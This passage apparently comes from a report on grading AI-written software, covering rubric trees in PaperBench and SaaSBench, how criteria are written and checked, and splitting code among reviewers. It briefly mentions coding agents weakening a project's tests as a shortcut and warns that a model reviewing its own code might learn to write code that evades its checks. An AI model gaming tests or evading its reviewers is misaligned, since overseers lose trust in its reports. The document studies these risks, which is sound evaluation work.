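Another way to calculate the grade is to add up the shares of the leaves that pass. At each level, a leaf or branch has a fraction equal to its weight divided by the total weight of itself and its siblings. Multiplying these fractions along the path to a leaf gives that leaf's share of the grade. An interface leaf is worth 2/4 × 1/4, or 12.5%. The heavier storage leaf is worth 1/4 × 3/4, or 18.75%, and the lighter one 6.25%. The documentation leaf is worth 25%. Three interface leaves and the heavier storage leaf pass, which again gives 56.25%. *RubricsTree* (2026), a grading scheme for AI health assistants, always gives siblings equal weights, which is the simplest version of this method.

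These shares are easy to overlook when writing a tree. The documentation leaf counts for twice as much as any interface leaf only because it is alone in its branch. Another application that also passed four of the seven leaves, but had working documentation and one more interface fault, would score 68.75%, which is 12.5 points higher. The shares also determine how much a wrong verdict from the judge changes the grade: 25 points for the documentation leaf, but about six for the lighter storage leaf.

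Splitting a leaf into smaller ones doesn't change the weight of its branch. If the author of the tree replaced the documentation leaf with ten detailed ones, the branch would still be worth 25% of the grade. An author can therefore add detail where it helps the judge without making that part of the application more important. But adding a new branch reduces the share of all the others. A security branch with a weight of 1 would cut the interface from 50% of the grade to 40%.

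PaperBench then averages the grades of the 20 papers, weighting each paper equally. The average leaf is worth 1.4% of the paper's grade in the smallest tree and 0.05% in the largest, so the total number of leaves in the benchmark is a poor guide to how much each one matters.

It is unclear whether weights arranged in a tree work better than a flat list of weights. Qian and colleagues kept the leaves and verdicts the same, changed only the formula, and checked how often the higher-scoring of two answers was the one people preferred. With one judge, this happened 73.2% of the time for the flat list and 72.6% for the tree. With another judge, it happened 73.0% and 71.3% of the time. But this only tests which of two answers scores higher, and different weights will often give the same result. The weights matter more when the grade itself is important, for example if a client will only accept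 an application that scores at least 60%.

A weighted mean also gives credit for parts that are of little use on their own. In *PRBench* (2026), where agents reproduce physics papers, the best agent scored 34% overall, but no agent completed any task from reading the paper to producing the right numbers. Someone who saw only the 34% might think the agent could reproduce about a third of the papers.

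### Grading the code without running it

PaperBench also has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, which skips the fresh run and uses only the Code Development leaves. Grading costs about $10 per submission, and the agents don't need expensive graphics processors.

The code-only grade is a weak substitute for the full one. For OpenAI's o1 model, the two had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean that one grade exactly predicts the other and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Differences in the code-only grade therefore account for about 23% of the variation in the full grade (0.48 squared). Even this may overstate how well the code-only grade works as a substitute, because the full grade includes the Code Development leaves, so the two are bound to be somewhat similar. The correlation also comes from a single model, so it doesn't show how well the code-only variant ranks different models, which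 is what many people use it for.

The scores by type of leaf suggest that the two grades differ because code that looks right to a judge often hasn't produced any results yet. In the full benchmark, o1 scored 43.3% on Code Development leaves, 4.5% on Execution leaves and 0% on Result Match leaves. Much newer models have replaced o1, so these scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now. But people showed the same pattern when Starace and colleagues asked researchers who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning to replicate some of the papers. Their best of three attempts at each of three papers averaged 72.4% on Code Development, 20.4% on Execution and 8.9% on Result Match.

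The code-only variant is still in use. *ReproAgent* (2026), a system for reproducing papers, reports results on Code-Dev with the same weighted leaves and average over 20 papers. OpenAI also includes a ten-paper version of PaperBench in its AI self-improvement tests for GPT-5.2-Codex.

### Adding automatic checks

PaperBench uses a model for every verdict, even on questions that a simple program could answer. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses programs for most of the grading and a model only for questions that need judgement. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete business application, such as an online forum, an accounting system or a booking service. The agent gets a requirements document, which averages 4,363 lines, and a file that clarifies ambiguous points. It has to leave the application running so that the grading system can test it.

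The tests consist of 5,370 nodes, which serve as leaf criteria. For the forum, one node checks that the site responds. Another creates a discussion topic and checks that it appears in the database. A third posts a reply and checks that the topic now has two posts, and a fourth creates a topic containing an unusual word and searches for that word. The judge in PaperBench has to find the right file, but that step is unnecessary here because the checks test what the application does.

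Each node has a maximum number of points and one of three scoring methods, including binary and weighted. Binary nodes, used for requirements such as access control, give full points only if every step passes. Weighted nodes, used for tasks with several steps, give points for the share of steps that pass. If three out of four steps pass on a 4-point node, weighted scoring gives 3 points and binary scoring gives none.

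The third method is for questions a program can't settle, such as whether a page has a sensible layout. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gets a short list of questions and some evidence, and returns a score. For the forum's home page, it gets a screenshot and the page's code, and decides whether there is a list of topics, a navigation bar, a way to browse categories and a professional layout. It gives one score from 0 to 6 for all four, so this node is graded holistically even though the overall scheme is decomposed. The model grades 402 nodes, or about one in thirteen.

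A task's grade is the points earned divided by the points available. The points available range from 174 to 1,489 per task, and the benchmark takes a plain average of the task grades so that the largest tasks don't dominate. Within a task, the points are simply added up, so adding nodes for one part of the application makes that part count for more unless the author lowers the points on each. In PaperBench, adding leaves within a branch doesn't make that branch count for more.

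### What happens when a check can't run

Some features depend on others. Nobody can reply to a topic in the forum if the application can't create topics. PaperBench puts earlier steps before later ones in the tree but doesn't record exactly which steps each leaf needs. SaaSBench records 6,167 dependencies between its nodes. If a node's prerequisite has not passed, the grading system skips the node and gives it zero points, but still counts the node's possible points in the total.

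A skipped node lowers the grade exactly as much as a failed one, although Ren and colleagues present skipping as a way to avoid penalising one basic fault many times. If the forum can't create an administrator account, it also loses the points for logging in, creating topics and categories, replying and searching. Skipping does improve the diagnosis, because the report shows one failure and a list of tests that never ran.

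Leaving skipped nodes out of the total would be worse, because an application that never started would be graded only on the few tests that could still run, and might score well. The best agent in the study, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code tool, scored 20.7%. The team examined 480 parts of the applications that two agents had built. In 63.5% of them the application never ran reliably, and in another 32.1% it responded but had unreliable foundations. Leaving out the skipped nodes would have hidden most of these failures.

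SaaSBench treats a failed call to the judge differently. If the model's service is down or its reply is in the wrong format, the grading system removes the node from both the points earned and the points available, so that an agent doesn't lose points because of someone else's outage. But removing the node has the same effect as assuming it would have scored as well as the rest of the application.

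Suppose that a task has 100 points, of which 80 come from automatic checks and 20 from the judge, and that the application earns 40 of the 80. If all the judge's calls fail, the grade is 40/80, or 50%, no matter how good the judged parts are. If the judge would have awarded 4 of its 20 points, the full grade would have been 44%, so the outage raises it by six points. If the judge would have awarded 16, the full grade would have been 56%, and the outage lowers it by six. In general, if *d* is the share of points removed, G′ the grade without them and *g* the grade the removed nodes would have earned, then

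G′ − G = d(G′ − g),

where G is the grade with every node included. The error is small when few points are missing, or when the missing nodes would have scored about the same as the others.

It's hard to tell whether losing judged nodes to failed calls would usually raise or lower a SaaSBench grade. Judged nodes mostly concern layout and code organisation, and agents usually scored worst on the group of nodes that covers these. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 2.7% on that group, compared with 22.8% for getting the application to start. This suggests that losing judged nodes would raise the grade. However, many of those low scores come from nodes that the system skipped. The judge normally gets a node only after its prerequisites have passed, so a node lost to a failed call belongs to a part of the application that at least partly works. That node might well have scored above the application's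 average, and losing it would then lower the grade.

The rule also covers replies that the grading system can't read, and these may not occur at random. If a very long or strange page tends to make the judge reply in the wrong format, the application avoids a low score for that page. Repeating the call until it returns a usable score would remove most of the problem. SaaSBench does log the points it removes, and it calculates a second grade from the automatic nodes alone, so failed judge calls can't change that grade.

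## Who writes the criteria, and how good are they?

PaperBench and SaaSBench grade against finished lists of criteria, so a fault that no criterion covers cannot lower the grade. If nobody wrote a criterion about reminders, the veterinary application could send none and still score 100%. Criteria can come from human experts, a model that studies the existing code, or asking the person who ordered the software.

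### What makes a good criterion

A criterion is atomic if it contains exactly one requirement that can fail on its own. "Clients can book and cancel appointments" is not atomic, because a pass/fail judge has no correct answer when booking works and cancelling does not. A criterion should also be self-contained, so that the judge doesn't have to guess what its author meant by a phrase like "cancellation works sensibly", and observable, so that the judge can check it against the code, the logs or the running application. "The application refuses to cancel an appointment 23 hours ahead" meets all three conditions.

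Qian and colleagues had a model check proposed criteria for similar properties, and check whether each one would separate better answers from worse ones. When a criterion needed splitting, the smaller criteria together had to cover its whole meaning. If an author splits "handles appointments" into booking and cancelling but forgets moving, an application that doesn't let anyone move an appointment will pass.

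Vague criteria make judges disagree, and overlapping ones count the same fault more than once. For example, "cancelling frees the slot" and "another client can book a cancelled slot" will nearly always pass or fail together. Missing criteria are the hardest defect to notice because nothing on the list looks wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), which looks for measurable signs of each defect, found that rubrics with missing criteria had about seven fewer criteria on average, but that the remaining ones still looked sound individually. Criteria that merged several requirements looked more relevant than separate ones, so checking only for relevance could favour merged criteria.

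### What experts add

Expert criteria are slow to write. An expert spent several full days writing each PaperBench tree with help from the paper's authors. At $100 an hour, the rate Starace and colleagues assumed for human grading, three eight-hour days would cost $2,400. That expense is easier to justify for a benchmark that many people will use than for a single veterinary application.

In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) compared expert-written and model-written criteria on the same work. Agents turned Figma designs into web pages, and three judge models scored 92 of these runs from logs of the agents' actions. In the older scheme, a model wrote eight scales with generic labels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". In the newer scheme, experts wrote four scales whose levels were separated by events a judge could find in the log. For example, on the published scale for checking the build,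 a run scores 3 if the code compiled, and 4 if the agent also opened a preview and fixed something it saw there.

The table shows Cohen's kappa for each pair of judges, in a version that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Pair of judges | Eight model-written scales | Four expert-written scales |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
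| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The paper gives the gain in the mean as 0.15, presumably from unrounded figures. Nearly all of it came from the two pairs that include Gemini, since Claude and GPT agreed about as well on the old scales as on the new ones. The new scales may therefore have helped mainly by changing how Gemini scored.

The comparison also changed the author, the number of scales and the wording at once, so it can't show that expertise made the difference. A model told to write observable boundaries might have done as well. Wording does seem to matter, because among the expert scales, judges agreed most on checking the build (0.67) and least on how well the agent organised the page into components (0.34), which is harder to judge from a log.

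Models can agree with each other and still be wrong. Gupta and Chandwani compared the models' scores for individual runs with a human expert's and found a kappa of only 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for the scales on how the agent worked. The expert looked at the pages and not the logs, so the 0.06 is not a fair test, but the 0.08 is also close to chance.

Correcting criteria drafted by a model takes people less work than writing them from scratch. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), a model drafts a rubric from a bug report and the fix that people made. Two developers then correct its mistakes, add anything missing and remove requirements that only that particular fix would meet. The judge model agreed less with human raters when it used the uncorrected draft, perhaps partly because the raters were using the corrected version.

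### Models that read the code first

A model given only a bug report has no information about how the project is organised, so its criteria tend to be vague. For one bug, the criteria required a fix to change "the kbd role implementation file" without naming the file. When the same model had access to the code, its criteria specified the file, transforms.py, and the class within it.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, turned this into a two-stage method. In the first stage, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project as it was before the fix. It can search files, read code and run commands, but it can't see the hidden tests or the human solution. It then writes a list of criteria in four groups:

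- whether the fix changes only what it needs to
- whether it does what the bug report asks
- whether it avoids shortcuts such as weakening the project's tests
- whether the code should run properly.

Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. In the second stage, another model, GPT-5, reads a proposed fix and marks each criterion pass or fail without running any code. The score is the weighted share of criteria that pass.

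To test the method, the team had two weaker models each make 16 attempts at every one of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, the team picked the attempt with the highest score and checked it with the hidden tests. The table compares this with other ways of choosing an attempt.

| How the team chose the attempt | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
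| Results on tests that a model wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a fix that a model wrote | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A model's direct estimate of correctness | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics closed 63% of the gap between random and perfect choice for the first model and 56% for the second. The direct estimate, a holistic judgement, closed 50% and 41%.

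Much of this advantage came from Sonnet reading the code. When it wrote the criteria from the bug report alone, the results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. That left Qwen3-32B at 36.6%, slightly below the direct estimate, so for that model, criteria written without seeing the code were no better than no criteria. Qwen3-Coder was still 2.6 points above its direct estimate.

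A criterion can be so specific that it fails a correct fix, for example by naming a class when the fix was made somewhere else. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at fixes that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7, and had GPT-5 classify the criteria those fixes failed. It judged 54% of the failures useful, often because the fix had missed the underlying cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% unhelpful, for example because the criterion demanded one particular solution or repeated another criterion. These shares are rough because they come from a model's classification of a subset of 100 issues.

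Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tried to fix this by telling the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution could meet. They also used the score as a grade, not just to choose between attempts. They scored 7,291 fixes from 15 systems, all with known hidden-test results. On the 400 issues that had both working and failing fixes, a working fix outscored a failing one 82.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

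The score was less reliable as a grade for a single fix. Working fixes averaged 0.836 and failing ones 0.513, but 17.9% of the failing fixes scored at least as high as the average working one. One fix scored 0.943 even though it contained a badly indented line that stopped the package from loading.

Some disagreements came from flaws in the tests. One bug report described a crash when a user entered an out-of-range year. Nine fixes handled this reasonably and scored 1.0, but all of them failed the tests, which required the exact text "0-0-0" even though it was not in the bug report.

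The criteria still somewhat favoured fixes that resembled the human solution. The rubrics ranked a working fix above a failing one 87.2% of the time when the working fix resembled the human solution, and 76.3% of the time when it did not. The agent was not given the human solution, but it may have learned it in training, since the benchmark is public.

It is unclear how many criteria a list should have. In *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), the Scale team argues that longer lists better distinguish similar attempts, and most of the models that wrote the best rubrics also wrote long ones. But Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with short lists. Gerek and colleagues tried lists averaging 10, 12 and 23 criteria on 44 issues and found almost no difference, although these were small fixes with little to list.

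Both studies are a long way from grading a whole application. The human solutions in SWE-bench Verified change a median of seven lines, and Gerek and colleagues set the number of criteria, *N*, from the number of lines, *L*, that the human solution changes:

N = min(60, round(8 + L/12)).

The list stops growing at 60 criteria, which it reaches at about 620 lines, so an application of 20,000 lines would get one criterion for every 333 lines. The veterinary application also has no human solution to measure, and it had no existing code for an agent to explore before the work began.

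### Splitting and filtering coarse criteria

Another way to improve a vague list is to try it out on sample answers. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a paper from Meta, call their version Recursive Rubric Decomposition. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the request and eight sample answers, then drafts a list of criteria.
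2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model treats it as too coarse and splits it into narrower ones.
3. A filter discards any criterion that favours a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, and any that largely repeats another.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filter has discarded 15 proposals.

The average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The last step is to set weights so that overlapping criteria don't dominate the score.

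The paper's mathematics shows why overlap matters. It gives an upper limit on the chance that the criteria, taken together, prefer the worse of two answers. The limit falls as this ratio rises:

(wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw),

where *w* holds the weights, *μ* measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, and *Σ* describes how much the criteria's errors vary and how far they vary together. Suppose that *m* criteria are equally informative, have equal weights, and have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair. By this measure they are worth only

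m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent criteria. With a correlation of 0.5, ten criteria are worth 1.8 independent ones and twenty are worth 1.9, so doubling the list achieves almost nothing.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions, including some about coding, with GPT-4o as the judge. With no criteria, GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time. With criteria that a model wrote from the question alone, it did so only 42.9% of the time, which is below chance. Letting the model see sample answers before writing the criteria raised this to 66.8%, and the full method, which also splits, filters and weights the criteria, reached 73.3%. Most of the improvement over criteria written from the question alone therefore came from seeing sample answers.

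The method would be hard to use on whole applications, because somebody would first need to build several versions of each one. It also aims to tell answers apart rather than grade them. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used the method's prompts to write 12,920 criteria for chat answers in Brazilian Portuguese, then discarded 34.9% of them using their own filters, including criteria that all 16 tested models passed. The average gap between neighbouring models grew by 47%, which helps with ranking. But a vet deciding whether to accept an application needs to know that its invoices add the correct tax, even if every agent gets that right.

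If the only aim is to rank programs, the judge may not need to score each one separately. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for predicting which of two pieces of code people will prefer, has the judge compare them on each criterion.

### Would the same criteria come out twice?

If a model rewrote the rubric, the grade would probably change. Gerek and colleagues generated three rubrics for each of 100 issues and found that the score for the same fix differed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another. An application that scores 65% under one rubric could easily miss a 60% pass mark under another. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as when the judge repeatedly marked the same fix against one rubric. The rubrics were about equally good at separating working fixes from failing ones, so regenerating them does less harm to rankings than to individual grades.

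*CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) measured the consistency of rubrics by comparing them directly. Its benchmark grades AI-written documentation for seven open-source projects. Three different models each wrote a rubric tree from a project's official documentation, and the team compared the trees in pairs. The average similarity was 73.65% for meaning and 70.84% for structure.

To compare meaning, CodeWiki matched each requirement with the closest one in the other tree and measured how similar the two texts were. Different requirements about the same project can score quite high on that measure. To compare structure, it used the depth of the trees, the number of items and the spread of weights, so two trees could match closely while covering different things. Neither figure is therefore the share of criteria that the trees have in common. Both figures compare different models,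 so they don't show how much one model's rubric would change on a second attempt. CodeWiki combines the three trees into one, which makes the result less dependent on any single model, but people have not checked the combined trees thoroughly.

### Drawing requirements out of a client

The vet who orders an application may be unable to write a specification, and may not have thought about much of what it should contain. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) get the requirements by having a model question the client. The model turns a one-sentence request into a tree of topics under five headings: an overview, the core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules and the user's experience. It then works through the tree, mostly asking the client to choose between options or rank them. The client can also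 answer "don't know" or "don't care". After each topic, the model summarises what it has learned and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, it writes a requirements document.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 cases based on real websites. For each case, a model wrote a detailed requirements document to represent what the client really wanted. Another model, which could see this document, played the client. A judge model then measured what share of those requirements appeared in the final document.

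| Model that wrote the final document | No questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline gain of 54% compares the tree with free conversation for Gemini, the model with the largest improvement. But free conversation made Gemini's documents worse than asking no questions did, and the tree's gain over asking no questions was 19%. For Claude, that gain was only about 4%.

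The gains carried over to finished software. Websites that Claude Opus 4.5 built from documents based on the tree of questions met 65.6% of the client's requirements, compared with 33.8% for websites built from documents written without questions. A model judged these results too.

A simulated client can take its answers from a complete document, but a vet may not know exactly what they want. Zhou and colleagues also tried the system with one real person on ten cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions. They warn that an early misunderstanding could influence all the later questions.

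Even the best documents left out about a third of what the client wanted. If the coding agent's instructions and the grading criteria come from the same document, those requirements will be missing from both the application and the criteria, so the application could still get full marks.

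## What happens when the code itself is divided among reviewers?

A rubric tree can only catch faults that its author thought to cover. Dividing the code needs no list of requirements, so reviewers may notice problems that nobody wrote a criterion for. A grader can give each reviewer one function, file or code change from the veterinary application, or have several reviewers read the same code for different kinds of fault. Each reviewer then has less to read or less to look for. But a reviewer who sees only one piece may be unable to tell whether it fits the rest.

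### Separating unrelated changes

Programmers call a change tangled when it does several unrelated jobs, such as adding reminders while reorganising the invoice code. According to *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), nearly 40% of agent-written pull requests combined several tasks, and excessive size was among the three most common reasons for rejecting them.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested whether untangling a change helps its reviewers. They recruited 12 professional developers, six doctoral students and ten master's students, who first added three small features to a Java arcade game of about 3,000 lines so that they would know the code. Everyone then reviewed the same 100 or so changed lines in seven files. The lines did two jobs: they gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour, and they moved a method that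 all the enemies used into one shared place. Half the participants received a single pull request, and the other half received one for each job. The team had planted three bugs, so each group of 14 could find 42 in total.

| | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s |

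Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.03. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Six of the 14 people with the tangled change raised one false alarm each, compared with one of the 14 in the other group. Even this result is fragile, because a two-sided exact test on those counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.08.

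The groups also understood the purpose of the changes equally well. Screen recordings suggest that the split might have reduced false alarms because reviewers with separate pull requests more often opened related files to see how the code fitted together. One reviewer of the tangled change wrongly complained that only one class used a certain method.

The experiment was too small to detect a moderate difference in bugs found, and 100 lines may not be enough to overload anyone. It therefore provides little evidence about how splitting the code would affect a reviewer facing thousands of lines.

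### Splitting a program so that people can repair it

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found much larger benefits on harder material. They had GPT-4 write programs for competition problems, then split each program into smaller functions, each with a description of its purpose. People then tried to repair the programs.

The team needed a way to measure whether a split was helpful. Its measure, assistive value, is

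η = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt,

where *q*(*t*) is the share of tests the program passes after someone has worked on it for time *t*, and *T* is the length of the session. This is the area under a graph of the program's quality over time, so it rewards both a better final program and a faster repair. Suppose that a program starts out passing 40% of its tests and the session lasts 60 minutes. If one split lets a programmer fix everything at minute 10, its assistive value is 10 × 0.4 + 50 × 1 = 54. If another delays the fix until minute 40, its value is 40 × 0.4 + 20 × 1 = 36.

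Wen and colleagues first collected repairs of the same programs split in different ways, and the programmers' comments on what had helped. They gave GPT-4 some of these as examples, and it used them to criticise, revise and rank new splits. An automatic check rejected any split that changed the program's output on the tests.

The study involved 30 programmers and 177 hours of work. Nineteen were non-experts, who could solve medium-level problems but rarely hard ones. The other 11 were experts, including six medallists from national or international programming olympiads. The programmers worked on 30 problems for which GPT-4's original program had failed at least one test.

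| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully repaired, original program | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Fully repaired, split program | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Increase in speed | 3.3 times | 2.4 times |

The paper's claim that non-experts solved 33.3% more problems refers to percentage points, so they solved more than twice as many. The increase in speed is measured by the time non-experts took to reach an average of 68% of tests passed, which fell from 40 minutes to 12. Non-experts working on the split programs did slightly better than experts working on the originals.

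Nearly all of the benefit came from hard problems. Splitting the code made little difference on problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes, which may partly explain why di Biase and colleagues saw so little effect on a 100-line change.

The way a program was split also mattered. In one case, GPT-4 put two special cases into their own functions, which helped people quickly notice that a third was missing. A mechanical rule that moved every condition and loop into its own function was less helpful to people. It also reduced the share of its own programs that GPT-4 fully repaired on one set of problems, from 18.3% to 16.7%. When people guessed which of two splits would be more helpful, they were right 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance.

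Splitting the code helped GPT-4 both repair and judge programs. Its accuracy in deciding whether its own programs worked rose from 10.2% to 42.9% on the same set of problems, and from 26.7% to 62.5% on another. The 42.9% is still below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers.

Models have improved a lot since this study, and competition problems are very different from the veterinary application. Each competition problem has a precise statement, a short program and a set of tests. Nobody could calculate the assistive value of a split without tests, and such short programs have few of the connections between files that cause trouble in large systems.

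### Reviewing fragments

Many early AI reviewers learned to comment on hunks, which are blocks of neighbouring lines in a diff. *SWR-Bench* tested two of them, Code-Reviewer and Llama-Reviewer, on whole pull requests by running them on each hunk and combining the comments, and their F1 scores were 6.1% and 7.2%. The best tool, PR-Review, gave a general-purpose model the whole diff with a carefully written prompt, and its F1 score averaged 18.7% across three models.

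This is weak evidence against splitting, because the hunk reviewers also ran on older and much smaller models. The breakdown of the scores is more informative. Llama-Reviewer found almost the same share of the real problems as PR-Review (23.1% recall, compared with 24.1%). But it reported about five problems per pull request, and only 4.3% of them matched a real one, compared with 15.4% for PR-Review.

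False alarms do more damage as code is divided into more pieces. Suppose that a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of correct files, and that a single flag fails the whole application. An application with 150 files, all correct, would have about a one in 2,200 chance of passing (0.95¹⁵⁰). A grader who divides code this finely needs reviewers who very rarely flag correct files, or a second check on each flag.

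Review comments are easier to act on when they address specific fragments of code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) studied AI review tools on GitHub and found that developers ignored most AI comments about a pull request as a whole, while comments on particular hunks of changed code were more effective. Even for the best tool, only 19.2% of valid comments led to a change, compared with 60% for human reviewers. A reviewer may still need to read much more than a few lines before writing a comment about them.

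### Giving the reviewer the whole repository

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI system that reviews one code change at a time but can search the whole repository and run code. Experienced engineers rated the comments GPT-5 made, with and without these abilities, on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had both abilities. The comparison didn't test repository access and code execution separately, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

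OpenAI also uses the reviewer on every pull request in its internal repositories. Developers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change. These figures show that developers find many of the comments useful, but not how many bugs the reviewer missed.

In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Trębacz had sometimes thought a comment was wrong, and only discovered after investigating for an hour that it was right. Trębacz also warned that developers were starting to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe. A further concern was that the same model writes and reviews the code, so it might learn to write code that avoids its own checks.

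The team chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms. It wanted comments that maximise

P(correct) × saved cost − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost.

For example, suppose a comment has an even chance of being correct, would save 60 minutes if it is, takes 10 minutes to check, and reduces trust by the equivalent of another 10 minutes if it is wrong. Its value is 0.5 × 60 − 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 15 minutes, so it is worth making. A minor style comment that is just as likely to be correct but would save only 5 minutes has a value of −12.5 minutes.

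A grader might weigh missed errors against false alarms differently than a developer would. When Trębacz and colleagues use automated checks to train models to write code, they prioritize catching errors and accept more false alarms. They warn against using one reviewer for both purposes. A tool that developers like may therefore be too lenient for deciding whether to accept the veterinary application.

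Repository access helped much less in *SWR-Bench*. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent that could explore the whole project had an F1 of 13.07%, compared with 11.65% when the model saw only the diff and a description of the change. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 12.15% and 11.67%. PR-Review's prompt made a much bigger difference than repository access, although these models are older than GPT-5 and had not been trained specifically for review.

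### Lost context and overload

Giving a reviewer more context can make its reviews worse. In *SWE-PRBench*, Deepak Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 100 pull requests with three fixed prompts. The shortest contained a summary and the diff, the next added information about the surrounding code, and the longest also included outlines of the tests. All eight models scored lower with the longest prompt than with the shortest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.122 on a scale that combines several measures of quality. On problems that depend on unchanged code in the same file, where extra context should help most, its score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when information about the surrounding code was added.

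Deepak Kumar concludes that the models struggled to focus on the changed lines. But every prompt was only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long, and the design aimed to give the diff only 40% of that space when all the extra material was present. The added context may therefore have pushed out part of the change. The models also couldn't look anything up, so the experiment doesn't contradict OpenAI's result.

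The relevance of the context seems to matter more than the amount. According to *AACR-Bench* (2026), a reviewer that receives irrelevant code from an automatic search does little better than one that receives none, and reliably catches only problems visible in the diff, such as spelling errors. Agents that look up code when they need it can avoid this problem. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), a model reviewed single hunks with neighbouring code and similar past changes. This context raised the score by 3.76 percentage points when the model listed every problem it found, but by only 1.16 points when it reported just the main one.

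People may face a similar trade-off. Rahman and colleagues use it to explain why latent bugs were least common in changes of around ten files. The evidence is weak, because pull request size explains only about 0.9% of the variation in which files had latent bugs. They also identified bug fixes by searching programmers' notes for words such as "fix", "error" and "fail", and they covered only files that a later pull request changed again. Many small changes may be quick patches to code that would soon have needed another fix anyway.

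The team advises programmers to keep code together when a reviewer has to understand it together, rather than making every change ten files long. For the veterinary application, one piece might contain the cancel button, the 24-hour rule and the code that sends reminders, even if these are in three different folders. A reviewer with that piece could notice that clients who cancel still get a reminder.

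Programmers sometimes split a large job into a series of changes that each build on the one before. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (2026) examines these chains in projects that use a review tool called Gerrit. Programmers have to merge the changes in order, and a revision to an early change can affect all the later ones. If a revision to the first change alters how the application stores appointments, an existing approval of the third may no longer be reliable. Existing automatic review tools process each change separately from the rest of the chain.

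Some teams divide the codebase instead. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 30% of the developers surveyed said AI had led them to narrow the range of pull requests they review, for example to a smaller part of the codebase. Reviewers can then get to know their part well, but two of them may have to talk to each other to find a fault that involves both their parts.

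### Specialist reviewers and a coordinator

In another approach, every reviewer reads the same code but looks for a different kind of fault. One might check security, another speed and another whether the code is easy to read. A coordinator then merges their comments and removes duplicates and mistakes. Since a single reviewer often stops after finding one or two problems, several specialists might find more between them.

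Hydra Reviewer uses 18 specialist agents. Each one drafts comments on its own aspect of the code, checks that they concern that aspect, and removes irrelevant material. A final model filters the results and combines them into one review. *Agents with Feelings?* (Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed, 2026) uses a simpler design. One agent covers defects, robustness and style, and another covers maintainability, performance and how easily programmers can extend the code. A supervisor sees the change and both reviews, and can send comments back for revision up to three times.

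*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) describes OpenCodeReview, which gives each file to its own agent, lets the agents explore the repository, and checks their findings in a separate stage. The coordinator in *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (2025) chooses the most relevant comment from several specialists. Choosing one comment may suit a programmer who wants a single useful suggestion, but a grader needs to know about every serious fault.

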